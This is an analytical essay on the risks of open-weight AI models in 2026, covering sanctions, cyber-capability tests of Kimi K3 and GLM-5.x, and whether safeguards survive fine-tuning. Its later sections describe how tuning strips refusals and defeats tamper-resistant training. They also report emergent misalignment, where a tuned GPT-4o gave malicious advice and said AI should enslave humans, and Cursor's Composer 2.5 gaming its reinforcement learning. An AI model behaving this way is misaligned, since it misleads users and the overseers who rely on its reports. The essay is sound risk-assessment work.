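Outsiders cannot work out from these statements how much of K3 came from American models. If Moonshot had collected ten million answers of 2,000 tokens each, it would have had 20 billion tokens, less than 0.4% of the 5.5 trillion on which Ai2 pretrained the much smaller Olmo 3. Moonshot could not have built K3 mainly from so little text. But changing a model's behaviour with supervised examples can take far less text than pretraining, so 20 billion good tokens might still have saved a great deal of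 work. Even if the accusation is true, K3 could still be mostly Moonshot's own achievement.

#### Sanctions and the Entity List

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in July that the administration could sanction Chinese companies found guilty of stealing intellectual property through distillation. Representative Bill Huizenga had already drafted legislation that would direct the government to identify offenders in China and Russia and consider sanctioning them through either the Commerce Department's blacklist or the president's emergency economic powers (Bloomberg's *US House to Weigh Penalties on AI Model Copying by Chinese Firms* (2026)). The U.S. House of Representatives' *Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026* (2026), introduced on 15 April, also addresses foreign adversaries who extract key features of closed American models.

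The Entity List is a blacklist of foreign organisations that need a licence to receive American goods or technology. In July the White House was reportedly considering adding Chinese AI laboratories to it. Zhipu's experience suggests that Americans could still use these laboratories' models without a licence, although GZERO Media wrote that a listing would effectively cut off that access. Zhipu was already on the list when Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to investigate the break-in it had suffered and Harvey tuned the same model for legal work. The list restricts what Americans send to a company, and they send it nothing when they download a published file. A listing could still make large American hosts nervous about signing the commercial agreement that K3's licence requires of them.

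To keep Americans from using K3, the government would have to restrict the model itself. That is a poor remedy for theft, because it would mostly burden businesses that had no part in the copying. Many of them pay Moonshot nothing, so the restriction might barely affect the company. Sanctions and chip controls at least affect the accused developer. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that on 16 November the Commerce Department issued a rule to stop Chinese developers from getting around chip controls by renting restricted chips in overseas data centres. But by November, American officials had not punished or restricted the Chinese AI companies themselves, according to Reuters' *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use*.

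### Models that nobody can recall

The argument from capability does not depend on whether a model is American or whether its developer trained it honestly. If a model can help someone cause mass harm, somebody must be able to withdraw it when that becomes clear. Anthropic disabled Fable 5 for everyone on the day it received the government's order. Z.ai could not do the same with GLM-5.3, even if it wanted to, because it cannot recall weights that people have already downloaded.

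The case for restricting some open-weight models is that, above some level of capability, the ability to withdraw a model is worth more than the benefits of publishing it. This can be true even if open weights don't usually do harm. The value of that ability depends on how long the danger lasts after people discover it. Suppose a model causes harm at a steady rate and people notice after a month. A closed provider stops the harm then, but with open weights it continues until defences catch up. If software developers fix the vulnerabilities by the third month, the open model does three times as much harm as the closed one. If the defence is a vaccine that arrives after three years, it does 36 times as much. The argument is therefore much stronger for biological weapons than for most hacking.

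Hacking, however, is the more concrete example. In September an American frontier developer reported on Zhipu's newest open-weight model, which is almost certainly GLM-5.3, judging by the dates. According to the committees, the model could build complete exploits by itself at a level comparable to Anthropic's Mythos Preview. Five months earlier, Mythos Preview had seemed too dangerous for general release.

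The Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2026), a think tank, argues for judging Chinese systems by what they can do and not just by how far they trail American ones. For example, GLM-5.3 became available for anyone to download five months after Mythos Preview, a similar model from a closed developer. The delay gave defenders time to prepare, but it did not make the model's dangerous skills harmless. The comparison also shows that a closed developer's restraint achieves little by itself, since others can release a similar model months later.

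#### Two bills in Congress

On 23 July Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act. It would make developers of the most powerful AI systems keep the technical ability to "throttle, suspend, or shut them down", as quoted by Lau and colleagues. The effect on published weights depends on what counts as a developer's system. A company could publish the weights and still comply if the term covers only copies on the developer's own servers. If it covers the model wherever it runs, no company could comply after publishing, so the law would in effect ban open release of the most powerful models.

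The second reading better fits the purpose of a kill switch, since a switch that stops only one of thousands of copies would be little use in an emergency. But the strongest open-weight models are less capable than the strongest closed ones, so a law limited to "the most powerful" systems might not cover them. Such a law would also be hard to enforce against Moonshot or Z.ai.

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in September. Reason's *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI* (2026) reports that the bill would outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with certain "precursor" traits, and pause advanced AI development. The ban on building these systems would apply to both open and closed developers. American companies would have no new models of that kind to publish, but people around the world would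 keep the weights they already had. If any existing open-weight model had one of the listed traits, the government would have to decide what to do about everyone with a copy.

As a less drastic measure, the Leadership Now Project, a group of business leaders, wants the government to have emergency power to halt the deployment of catastrophically risky models. Officials could use that power on a closed model at any time, but on an open-weight model only before release, when they know least about how people will use it.

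### What a wider ban could achieve

Chinese open-weight models are freely available online, and Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution says a general ban could conflict with the First Amendment's protection of speech. Daniel Remler of CNAS adds that the administration may worry about harming start-ups and weakening support for open-source AI. Instead of a ban, both prefer government purchasing rules and published findings about security risks, according to Outlook India's *US Lawmakers Eye Curbs on Chinese AI as Tech Rivalry Deepens*.

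A ban would also do little about criminals. In late September and early October, someone broke into several of South Korea's largest banks and other financial institutions. The committees present this as an early warning, citing public reports that the attacker used a Chinese open-source hacking tool powered by a DeepSeek model. The case is good evidence that criminals use open-weight models, but a poor reason to ban American businesses from using them, since such a ban would not have stopped the attacker.

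Such a ban would have some effect on models as large as K3, because criminals would find it harder to get a company to host one, but it would barely affect smaller models. American hubs could delete their copies of Qwen and the models derived from it, but the originals would still be on ModelScope in China, and nobody has a list of the copies on private machines.

American businesses would bear most of the cost. According to Uren, open-weight models, most of them Chinese, supplied 60% of the tokens that American customers requested through OpenRouter in August. American models can cost up to 30 times as much per token. Uren therefore wants the government to build up an American alternative rather than only obstruct Chinese models, and considers this the committees' best idea. Their proposed initiative would combine public computing power, shared model-testing facilities, and lawful access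 to frontier models.

But this remedy for dependence on China conflicts with the argument from capability. The committees warn that Zhipu gives away powerful hacking skills, but they also want an American open-weight model that can compete with the Chinese ones. To compete with GLM-5.3 in security work, an American model would need many of the same skills, and its developer couldn't recall it either. If Congress prohibited American companies from publishing such a model while Chinese companies still published them, American defenders who wanted one would have to use Zhipu's. The committees could avoid this conflict by supporting strong American models for ordinary business and keeping the most dangerous skills out of them, but they would then have to accept a Chinese lead in open models for security.

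### China's own debate

China could settle part of the American debate by no longer releasing its models' weights. On 17 July, the day after K3's debut, President Xi Jinping told the World AI Conference in Shanghai to "seize this rare, historic opportunity to encourage open-source", but he also warned about the pace of AI's progress. The Wire China (2026) observes that open weights have suited both Beijing and Chinese companies so far, but that limits may now be necessary.

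China's reasons for staying open are mostly competitive. Export controls have left Chinese companies short of advanced chips, and publishing weights brings them help from developers around the world. It also spreads Chinese technology abroad, and Xi has presented it as a fairer alternative to closed American models. Global Times says China's support for open source is "consistent and clear".

Beijing has nevertheless been considering limits on overseas access to China's leading models, according to Outlook India. It is unclear from the reports whether it is more concerned about safety, giving foreign competitors an advantage, or revenue. A government worried about safety would also want to limit dangerous models at home, while one worried about competition would keep them available to Chinese companies.

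The Chinese government would find it almost impossible to keep an open-weight model from foreigners while leaving it available in China, because people abroad can download the weights too. It would have to stop the developer from publishing the weights and have the model offered to Chinese users through a controlled service, as American companies do with their closed models. Chinese businesses would then lose the freedom to run and tune the model themselves.

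Such a decision would help American politicians who want to rely less on China, and it would slow the spread of the most capable open-weight models more than any American ban could. It would also leave Airbnb, Harvey and thousands of smaller users with ageing versions and no free successor, unless an American or European company published one. K3 and GLM-5.3 would stay in circulation either way.

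## How much an open release adds to existing risks

Marginal risk is the risk that a release adds beyond what existing models and other sources already make possible. Suppose a new open-weight model can explain how to break into an old web server. Publishing it adds almost no risk if a search engine finds the same instructions in a minute, but a lot if only a few intelligence agencies could do it before. Telling these cases apart requires comparing the model with existing alternatives, not just testing it by itself, and people who disagree about open weights have often chosen different comparisons.

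### A six-step framework

Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, adapted a method from computer security to make that choice explicit. Their 25 authors include academics as well as staff of Meta, Hugging Face and EleutherAI, which publish or host open models. For each kind of misuse, they ask an analyst to:

1. Name the threat, including who would misuse the model, how, and with what resources.
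2. Estimate how much risk already exists without open models.
3. Describe the existing defences, such as spam filters or criminal laws.
4. Look for evidence that open models add to the risk despite those defences.
5. Consider how easily people could build new defences, possibly with the same models.
6. State the assumptions and uncertainties behind the answer.

Kapoor and colleagues checked seven earlier studies, each about a different kind of misuse, against these steps and found six of the analyses incomplete. The study of biological weapons, for example, did not establish how much risk existed before open models. The incomplete studies could not show on their own that open models had made anyone less safe, though that doesn't make them wrong.

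Kapoor and colleagues then assessed the marginal risk in two cases themselves. They judged it low for attackers searching software for flaws. Attackers and defenders had long used automated tools for this, and the researchers knew of no evidence that criminals had succeeded in doing it with open models. For sexual images of real people made without their consent, they judged the marginal risk considerable. Photoshop and simpler AI tools already existed, but people can tune an open image model to depict a particular person, and anyone can then use the tuned version without special skill.

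The finding about software is now out of date. Kapoor and colleagues assumed that better models would not dramatically change the balance between attackers and defenders. They stated this assumption, as their sixth step requires, so a reader in 2026 can see what to recheck.

The framework's creators acknowledge that it doesn't weigh the risks of a release against its benefits and can't cover dangers that nobody has thought of. A developer could find a real marginal risk and still be right to publish the model if it helps enough people.

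### OpenAI's worst-case study of gpt-oss

OpenAI used this kind of reasoning before it published gpt-oss in August 2025. Its *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) describes two questions the company set out to answer. The first was whether a hostile tuner could raise the model to "High" capability, which in biology means giving novices meaningful help to create a known threat. The second was whether the release would significantly advance what open-weight models could do in biology.

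Wallace and colleagues tuned gpt-oss for harm to simulate an attacker who has strong technical skills, specialised data and a computing budget in the millions of dollars, but who could not train such a model from scratch. They used OpenAI's own training methods and removed nearly all the model's refusals.

In biology, the tuned gpt-oss model scored one point higher than OpenAI's closed o3 model on one of four internal tests and lower on the other three. It did worse than human experts at finding mistakes in laboratory procedures. On tests run with SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, it did about as well as o3 and three to five points better than DeepSeek's R1 with web browsing. Training gpt-oss for hacking hardly helped, and without hints neither it nor o3 could complete any of five simulated network attacks.

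OpenAI concluded that gpt-oss might add slightly to biological risk, and it published the weights. Wallace and colleagues tuned gpt-oss for harm but did not tune the competing open-weight models they compared it with. They therefore probably underestimated what an attacker could already do with those models, and overestimated how much risk gpt-oss adds.

But the answer depended heavily on the open-weight competitors available that summer, which were DeepSeek R1, Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking. If their developers had kept them closed, the same gpt-oss might have counted as a significant advance in biology, and OpenAI would have had a reason to hold it back. The study also can't be used to judge a release today. Wallace and colleagues expected that even small open-weight models might eventually reach High capability if progress continued.

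### The lag in hacking skills

A simple way to compare open and closed models is to count the months between the release of a closed model and the release of an open model that matches it. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) reports that the research institute Epoch AI estimated this lag at six months to a year for general capability, and that the 2026 International AI Safety Report repeated the estimate.

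In July 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) measured how far open-weight models lag behind the frontier in hacking. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* covers Z.ai's GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek's V4-Pro. AISI gave each model 70 short tasks, such as finding a flaw in a program or breaking weak encryption. The easiest 18 tasks were for a technically minded novice, and the hardest eight normally need over ten years' experience. Each model had five attempts at every task.

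AISI also ran longer tests on cyber ranges, which are simulated networks that a model has to attack without human help. One of them, "The Last Ones", requires 32 steps across about 20 computers. AISI estimates that this would take a human expert 20 hours.

| AISI's comparison | GLM-5.2 | DeepSeek V4-Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Closed models with similar results on short tasks | Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, 4 months older | Claude Opus 4.5, 5 months older |
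| Result on "The Last Ones" | Similar to Opus 4.5, almost 7 months older | Worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, 7 months older |
| Cost per short task, with the closed model's cost in brackets | $6.12 ($15.17) | $0.28 ($12.50) |
| Cost of a full-length simulated attack, with the closed model's in brackets | $46 ($85) | $1.19 ($85) |

AISI summarises the lag as 4 to 7 months, down from the 6 to 10 months it measured for open-weight models released between January and September 2025. This range fits GLM-5.2 well but understates V4-Pro's lag. Sonnet 4.5 was not among the best closed models at hacking even when it came out, so V4-Pro's lag on the long simulation must be more than seven months. AISI gives the simulations less weight because it has only a few of them, and because a model may get stuck through poor planning rather than lack of hacking skill. But real attacks also require planning, so the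 weaker results are still relevant.

The American testing centre, CAISI, reached a similar result for the same model. Its *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) puts the model level with Opus 4.6, from February 2026, in hacking skills and with GPT-5.2, from December 2025, in overall capabilities. That is a lag of about four months in hacking and six overall.

A cheaper model lets an attacker make more attempts for the same money. For the price of one long run with Opus 4.5, an attacker could pay for 71 with V4-Pro. More attempts help a model that succeeds occasionally, but not one that always gets stuck at the same step. Wallace and colleagues estimated that gpt-oss would need 367 attempts per problem to solve three quarters of their professional-level security puzzles. An attacker could make that many attempts on a private copy of a program, but hundreds of failed attempts against a live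 company network would probably attract attention. The prices are also only a rough guide, because they are the developers' advertised rates and AISI didn't run the open-weight models on the developers' own services. AISI's costs per short task include only problems that both models solved every time.

AISI sees the lag between closed and open-weight models as time for defenders to prepare before anyone can download a model with similar skills and without a closed provider's safeguards. Only defenders who can use the best closed models benefit fully from that time. The lag also does not predict when open-weight models will catch up with a particular closed model. In April 2026, AISI observed some of the largest jumps in hacking skill it had recorded, in Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, but warned that its results could not show whether open-weight models would make similar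 jumps.

### The British and American test of Kimi K3

Moonshot began offering K3 through its own service on 16 July, eleven days before it published the weights. This gave UK AISI and CAISI time to test the model together before the weights were public. They reported their first results on 23 July in *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026).

The institutes' main test was ExploitBench, from Carnegie Mellon University. It gives a model 41 known flaws in the part of the Chrome browser that runs web programs, and measures how far the model gets in turning each flaw into a working attack. The most serious outcome is arbitrary code execution, which lets the attacker run any program on the victim's machine. The institutes also used "The Last Ones". The exact ExploitBench averages come from The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*.

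| Test | GLM-5.2 | Kimi K3 | Strongest American models, average |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench score | 24.4% | 32.2% | 76.2% |
| Flaws turned into arbitrary code execution | 0 of 41 | 0 of 41 | 20 of 41 |
| Average step reached in "The Last Ones" | 11 of 32 | 17 of 32 | 28.5 of 32 |

K3 was clearly better than GLM-5.2 but far behind the American models, which the institutes did not name (Shen, 2026, *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*). Small differences in scores on this benchmark mean little. CAISI had reported 21.4% for GLM-5.2 on the same benchmark only two weeks earlier.

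The averages don't show that K3 completed all 32 steps of "The Last Ones" in one of ten attempts. The two most reliable closed models did so six and seven times. UK AISI and CAISI concluded that K3 could attack "small, weakly defended and vulnerable enterprise systems" by itself if someone gave it initial access and told it to attack. The simulated network in "The Last Ones" had no active defenders and was designed to contain a route to the end.

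K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting any of this. The institutes had to switch off the American models' outer safeguards to measure their full ability, but ordinary customers can't switch them off. The gap between 32% and 76% is therefore a difference in skill, while the marginal risk depends on what a criminal can use. Someone with an ordinary account may get more help with an attack from K3 than from a much stronger model that blocks the request. To measure this, the institutes would have to repeat the test with the American safeguards on and someone trying to get past them.

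In *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*, Irregular tested the published weights on its own machines. K3 was the first open-weight model to solve any of the company's multi-stage attack scenarios. Among publicly evaluated models, closed ones began solving them early in 2026, some months before K3. K3 solved none of a harder set of tasks that required finding new flaws in real software.

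K3 was much weaker at hacking than in other areas, and The Decoder suggests that distillation is the reason. If Moonshot trained K3 on Claude's answers, as the White House science adviser alleges, few of those answers would have covered advanced hacking, because Anthropic's filters block it. The results also fit a simpler explanation, that Moonshot had not trained K3 much for security work. Z.ai did train GLM-5.3 for security work, and that model was far better at hacking than GLM-5.2.

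### Kimi K3.1 Pro

Moonshot's next model made the skill gap look less permanent. K3.1 Pro scored 81.0% on Moonshot's internal test of finding and exploiting software flaws (The Indian Express, *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model*), while K3 had scored 33% (Constantin, 2026, *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*). These scores can't be compared with the American models' 76.2%, which comes from a different test, ExploitBench.

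K3.1 Pro would have scored even higher if Moonshot had not removed hacking material from its training data and reinforcement-learning tasks. A similar version trained without these precautions scored 90.5%. In *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, Maier (2026) calls the company's account of this unusually frank for a launch post.

The precautions reduced a potential gain of 57.5 points by 9.5, or about a sixth. Moonshot deliberately kept the model's general coding skills, and much of hacking is reading code closely and working out how it can fail. A developer that wants an excellent programming model may therefore have to accept one that is fairly good at hacking.

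Moonshot says it aims to avoid publishing weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability". This is a lenient marginal-risk standard because it compares a release with the best model of any kind. An open-weight model meets it whenever some closed model is better, even if only a few trusted partners can use the closed model. K3.1 Pro was a large advance over K3, which anyone could already download.

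### How small increases add up

Wallace and colleagues warned over a year before Tse and colleagues that small increases in risk can add up, and asked developers to consider a model's absolute risk as well as its marginal risk. Models' hacking skills have since developed much as they feared. In August 2025, a version of gpt-oss that OpenAI had tuned for hacking could not complete a single simulated network attack without hints. That November, CAISI found Kimi K2 Thinking only modestly better than an earlier DeepSeek model, particularly in hacking. By June 2026, GLM-5.2 was getting a third of the way through the simulation "The Last Ones", and in July K3 finished it once. Although the simulations differed, the results clearly show hacking skills improving.

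A developer can still truthfully say that its own release changed little. Z.ai published GLM-5.2 on 16 June, and Moonshot published the stronger K3 on 27 July. If Z.ai had kept its model closed, an attacker who wanted one that good would have waited at most 41 days, provided they could run K3 or find a company to host it. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026) calls this wait the substitution time and distinguishes it from the lag between open and closed models, which was about four months for GLM-5.2.

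If both companies had withheld their models, the delay would have been longer, and if every capable developer had done so, it might have lasted years. So Z.ai can be right that its release made little difference while critics are right that open releases together made a large one. Marginal risk is a reasonable measure for one company's decision, but a government considering a rule for all developers needs to estimate their combined effect.

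Evaluators could measure that effect by comparing each new model with a fixed reference point, such as the open-weight models of August 2025, as well as with the previous month's models.

### Attack and defence in software and biology

Even a large increase in capability might leave people no worse off if it helped defenders more than attackers. This is plausible in software. Although attackers need only one flaw and defenders have to protect against all of them, defenders have the source code, can monitor their own systems and can search for flaws before releasing a program. Kapoor and colleagues thought this better access would favour defenders whether the model was open or closed.

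Defenders also have to fix the flaws they find, however. Suppose a model helps a software project find 100 flaws a week, but its volunteers can fix only 40. The backlog grows by 60 a week, and an attacker with the same model can find those flaws too. *Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics?* (2026) therefore recommends comparing the total cost of defence at a fixed standard of quality, not the price of the model. A cheap open-weight model that raises many false alarms can increase the cost of dealing with possible flaws even as it lowers the cost of finding them. The same model could save money if defenders used it to sort reports, draft repairs or examine private code that they can't send to another company.

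*Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) acknowledges that adversaries can use open weights too, and takes this as another reason for defenders to have frontier AI. This reasoning is sound once attackers have a capable model, but it doesn't show that publishing the next model's weights is wise, because a developer could give that model to defenders alone.

Defenders have fewer of these advantages in biology, since a vaccine takes far longer to develop and distribute than a software fix. But attackers also need materials, equipment and practical laboratory skill, and a model can't supply all of these. Kapoor and colleagues cited two studies from early 2024 in which language models did not make the information needed for a biological attack significantly easier to access than the internet already does. They added that information might not be the main barrier.

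Those studies tested models that are now old. By July 2025 OpenAI was treating ChatGPT Agent, a closed product, as having High capability in biology. The best open-weight models should have reached a similar level by now if they trail closed ones by a year or less in biology, but the British measurement of the lag covers only hacking, and AISI warns against applying it to anything else. In CAISI's tests, GLM-5.2 answered sensitive biological questions much more often than American models did, though less often than other Chinese models. CAISI did not check whether the answers were correct, so the result shows how readily the model answers, not how useful its answers would be.

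The public evidence on hacking is much better than the evidence on biology, although a mistake about biology could do far more harm. Supporters of open release can reasonably cite Hugging Face's use of GLM-5.2 as evidence that defenders benefit in software, but that example is very little evidence that open models would help people defend against a disease.

### Documented misuse

The best-documented harm from open weights is the use of open image models to make sexual pictures of people without their consent. Kapoor and colleagues list several such incidents. The link to open weights is strong because the harm depends on what downloaded models allow, such as tuning a model on one person's face and running it without a provider's filter. These cases provide little evidence about whether an open-weight language model will help someone break into a bank.

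The attack on South Korean banks, in which the attacker reportedly used a tool powered by a DeepSeek model, is more relevant but harder to interpret. The House committees that cite it are relaying other people's findings. Even if the findings are right, to blame open weights investigators would have to show that the attacker used downloaded weights or a host that did no monitoring. A tool can also call a DeepSeek model through the company's own service, where DeepSeek can monitor and block users just as a closed provider can. Investigators would also have to show that the model made a difference, since criminals were robbing banks online long before it existed.

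Advertisements on criminal forums are even weaker evidence. In 2024, Kapoor and colleagues noted that sellers were offering AI tools for finding software flaws, but nobody could tell whether those tools used open models, and the sellers have an incentive to exaggerate.

Closed providers can often give much better evidence about misuse of their own models. In August 2025 Anthropic described a criminal who had used Claude to steal data and extort the victims. Claude helped choose what to steal and how much ransom to demand. Anthropic also reported that North Koreans had used Claude to fraudulently get remote jobs at American companies, and that a low-skilled criminal had used it to build ransomware to sell to others (The Decoder's *Anthropic teams up with OpenAI for security tests*). Anthropic runs the model on its own servers, so it can link an account to what its user did. It also had little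 commercial reason to make up reports of crimes involving its own product.

These cases show that closed models help criminals too, and a fair estimate of marginal risk has to take that into account. But counting known incidents would not show which kind of model criminals use more. Anthropic can find misuse by examining activity on its service, while misuse of a downloaded model is usually discovered only if the attacker leaves traces or the police seize a computer. Claude could have more known incidents than GLM-5.2 only because its misuse is easier to detect.

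### Measurements that would settle the question

In the most useful missing experiment, researchers would give volunteers of similar skill harmless tasks that stand in for the difficult parts of an attack. One group would have only the internet, another a closed model with its safeguards on, and a third an open-weight model without refusals. The difference between the last two groups would estimate how much open weights add for people of that skill. If those two groups performed equally well, the case for restricting that open-weight model would be weak. If novices with the open-weight model did almost as well as experts, publishing the next one without restrictions would be hard to defend.

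Evaluators should also test the models they compare under the same conditions. OpenAI tuned gpt-oss for harm but did not tune the competing models, and the British and American institutes tested closed models without the outer safeguards that customers face. A fairer comparison would give every open-weight model the same tuning budget and give testers the same amount of time to get past each closed model's safeguards. For biology, governments could publish the lag in months, as AISI does for hacking, while keeping the tasks secret.

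Measuring a model's capability alone would not show whether its release helps attackers or defenders more. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* identifies two missing quantities: how much extra defensive work gets done when more people have a model, and whether it costs less to turn the model's skills into attacks or into protection. Software companies could supply part of the answer by recording how many flaws people find with open-weight models, how long repairs take and when customers install them. If the time from discovery to installation fell as models improved, that would support the case for giving defenders the weights.

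Finally, investigators could record more about the models they find in real attacks. A useful incident report would name the model, explain how investigators identified it, and state whether the attacker used downloaded weights or a hosted service, and whether anyone had tuned the model. It would also estimate what the attacker could have done without the model. A few dozen such reports, including some on attacks that used closed models or no AI, would be more informative about marginal risk than another benchmark.

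## Whether safeguards survive tuning

A developer can build a safeguard into the weights by training the model to refuse dangerous requests or by keeping it from learning the dangerous material. Further training undoes refusals quickly and cheaply. Teaching the model the missing material takes much more effort, although researchers have shown this mainly with small models and in biology.

### Refusal and ignorance

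Two models can both fail to give a useful answer about how to make a virus more infectious, but for different reasons. One was pretrained on text about the subject and later trained to decline such questions, while the other was never trained on text about it.

Refusal is close to a single behavior that a model applies to thousands of topics. Tuning on a few consistent examples can change that behavior across all of them, and the facts needed for an answer are still in the weights. A model that lacks the facts has to learn them from documents that somebody must find or write. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) quotes earlier research that compares the effect of ordinary tuning to a "wrapper" around abilities that the model keeps.

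A model whose knowledge of a subject is suppressed can perform the same on a test as one that never learned the subject. Unlearning, which trains a finished model to do badly on a chosen subject, can produce this result. Researchers can check for suppressed knowledge by briefly tuning the model on that subject. If unlearning only suppressed the knowledge, it returns much faster than the model could have learned it from scratch.

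### Accidental loss

Tuners can weaken a model's refusals without meaning to. Qi, Zeng and colleagues first demonstrated this in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (2023). They tuned Meta's Llama 2 and OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo on popular datasets of harmless questions and answers, and both models then complied with harmful requests more often. After tuning on one of these datasets, Llama 2's rate of harmful answers rose from 0.3% to about 16%.

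Newer models have the same weakness. *TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) tested 21 open-weight models from the Llama, Qwen and Mistral families, each with at most about 8 billion weights. It scored answers to harmful requests from 0 to 1, based on whether the model complied and how specific and convincing its answer was. The instruction-following version of Llama 3 8B averaged 0.35 after harmless tuning and 0.85 after deliberately harmful tuning.

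The 0.35 is close to a worst case. For each kind of tuning, the researchers tried 40 combinations of training settings and kept the most damaging one among those that lowered the model's score on a general knowledge test by no more than a tenth. A company chooses its settings to do well on its own task, so its tuning may do much less damage. But it could choose damaging settings without noticing, because the model would still do well on general tests.

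#### Emergent misalignment

Tuning a model on a narrow task can also change behaviour that seems unrelated to the training data. Betley, Tan and colleagues named this effect in *Emergent Misalignment* (2025). They tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on about 6,000 programming examples in which the model gave users insecure code without warning them. The tuned model then gave malicious advice in conversations unrelated to programming, and sometimes said that AI should enslave humans. About a fifth of its answers to a selected set of open-ended questions were of this kind. The open-weight Qwen2.5-Coder-32B showed the effect too, though less strongly.

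The researchers also trained a model on the same insecure code but changed the requests so that users asked for insecure code for a security class. That model did not become malicious, so the code alone was not the cause. A plausible explanation is that the first model learned a general tendency to deceive users, which would also have made it more likely to produce the code in its training examples.

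Emergent misalignment differs from a loss of refusals. The model tuned on insecure code still refused most plainly harmful requests, so testing only for refusals would have missed most of the problem.

Few companies would deliberately train on insecure code, but bad examples can get into a large dataset, and reinforcement learning can reward tricks that nobody intended. Cursor found Composer 2.5 recovering deleted code from leftover files instead of rewriting it. No public evidence shows that this affected the model's other behaviour, but a company that finds such a trick has good reason to check whether it has.

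#### Tuning in good faith

Tse and colleagues list the accidental loss of safeguards among the main accident risks of open weights. For a company, the consequences depend on who can send requests to the tuned model. Airbnb's Qwen model summarises support calls, so a caller has little chance of getting its help with a weapon. Cursor's customers can ask for any program they like, so if tuning has weakened the model's refusals, they could get one it should have refused to write. A company that publishes its tuned model may also be giving malicious users a model whose safeguards it weakened by accident.

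The cheapest precaution is to run the same safety tests on the base and tuned models and compare the results. The tests should include both requests the model ought to refuse and open-ended questions outside the company's field.

Companies that tune in good faith can also use defences that don't work against attackers. Hossain and colleagues describe methods that add safety examples during tuning or repair the model afterwards. They consider these methods useful mainly to commercial tuning services, because nobody can force a person who downloads a model to apply them. But a company that wants to keep the safeguards can choose to use these methods. It can also put filters around the finished model that its customers can't switch off.

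### Deliberate loss

In *The Safety Gap Toolkit*, Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues (2025) measured the capabilities that refusals hide by comparing models before and after removing their safeguards. They used Llama 3 models with 1 billion to 405 billion weights and Qwen 2.5 models with 0.5 billion to 72 billion.

The researchers asked models open-ended questions about biological weapons, chemical weapons and cyberattacks, and counted how often each model complied. They tested the models' knowledge with WMDP, a multiple-choice test of harmless questions on related science. They multiplied the compliance rate by the test score to estimate what they call effective dangerous capability.

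In biology, most of the original Llama models complied with fewer than 5% of the dangerous requests. Without safeguards, compliance rose to as much as 95%, while scores on the knowledge test barely changed. They ranged from about 55% for the smallest Llama to 85% for the largest. Meta's safety training had therefore made the models refuse dangerous requests without removing their knowledge of biology.

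The difference between a model with and without safeguards, which the researchers call the safety gap, grows with model size. With the figures above, a model that scores 85% on knowledge goes from 0.85 × 0.05 ≈ 0.04 with safeguards to 0.85 × 0.95 ≈ 0.81 without them, while one that scores 55% reaches only about 0.52. Someone who tested both models with their safeguards on would find them about equally safe.

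These products of compliance and accuracy exaggerate how dangerous small models are. A model that guessed at random would get a quarter of the four-option questions right, so at 95% compliance it would score 0.24. O'Brien and colleagues found that always choosing the longest answer gets 46% on the biology questions, not far below the smallest Llama's score. The multiplication also assumes that a model answers dangerous questions as accurately as harmless ones. The gap almost certainly grows with model size, but the products do not measure how much a model would help a real attacker.

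Removing safeguards can make a model worse at other tasks. Models whose safeguards were removed through tuning scored 10 to 30 percentage points lower on harmless trivia, though the drop was smaller for larger models. Another method of removing safeguards, which involves no training, barely changed the quality of the models' answers, so defenders can't count on removal making a model worse.

Hossain and colleagues found that, for each of the 21 models they tested, at least one attack raised the score for harmful answers above 0.74 without greatly reducing general ability. In a smaller trial on larger models, Llama 3 70B reached 0.93, compared with 0.83 for the 8-billion-weight version after the same kind of attack. Neither study included a model as large as Kimi K3, which may be too expensive for more people to tune. But according to Casper and colleagues, people have already shared thousands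 of text models tuned specifically to disable safeguards.

### Tamper-resistant training

Some researchers have tried to make refusals last by rehearsing the attack during training. In a method called TAR, the developer's training program repeatedly simulates a hostile tuner, looks at how the model behaves after the simulated attack, and adjusts the original weights so that the next attack will achieve less. In simplified form, it looks for weights θ that make this quantity small:

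average over attacks a of L_harm(a(θ)) + λ · L_work(θ)

a(θ) stands for the weights after a simulated attack. L_harm is large when the attacked model gives harmful help, and L_work is large when the unattacked model does badly at ordinary tasks. The number λ sets the balance between these two terms. The developer can simulate only some of the attacks people might try, and real attackers can train for longer than the simulated ones did.

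Some researchers initially reported defences that resisted thousands of training steps, where a step is one adjustment of the weights. *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (2024), by Qi, Wei and colleagues, then re-examined TAR and a similar defence, RepNoise, and found that small differences in training settings were enough to defeat them. The original tests had shown that the defences held against particular attacks, which readers could easily mistake for general durability. A review by Casper and colleagues, cited by Hossain and colleagues, found that the best defences last only several hundred steps when outside teams test them.

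TAR also damaged the model it protected. Hossain and colleagues tested the public TAR version of Llama 3 8B and found that its worst score after an attack was 0.12 lower than the undefended model's. But the TAR version's score on a general knowledge test had fallen from about 45% to 18% before anyone attacked it. About 8 points of that drop came from answers in the wrong format, and the rest came from wrong answers. This loss of capability may also explain some of the apparent safety, because a less capable model gives less specific and less convincing harmful answers.

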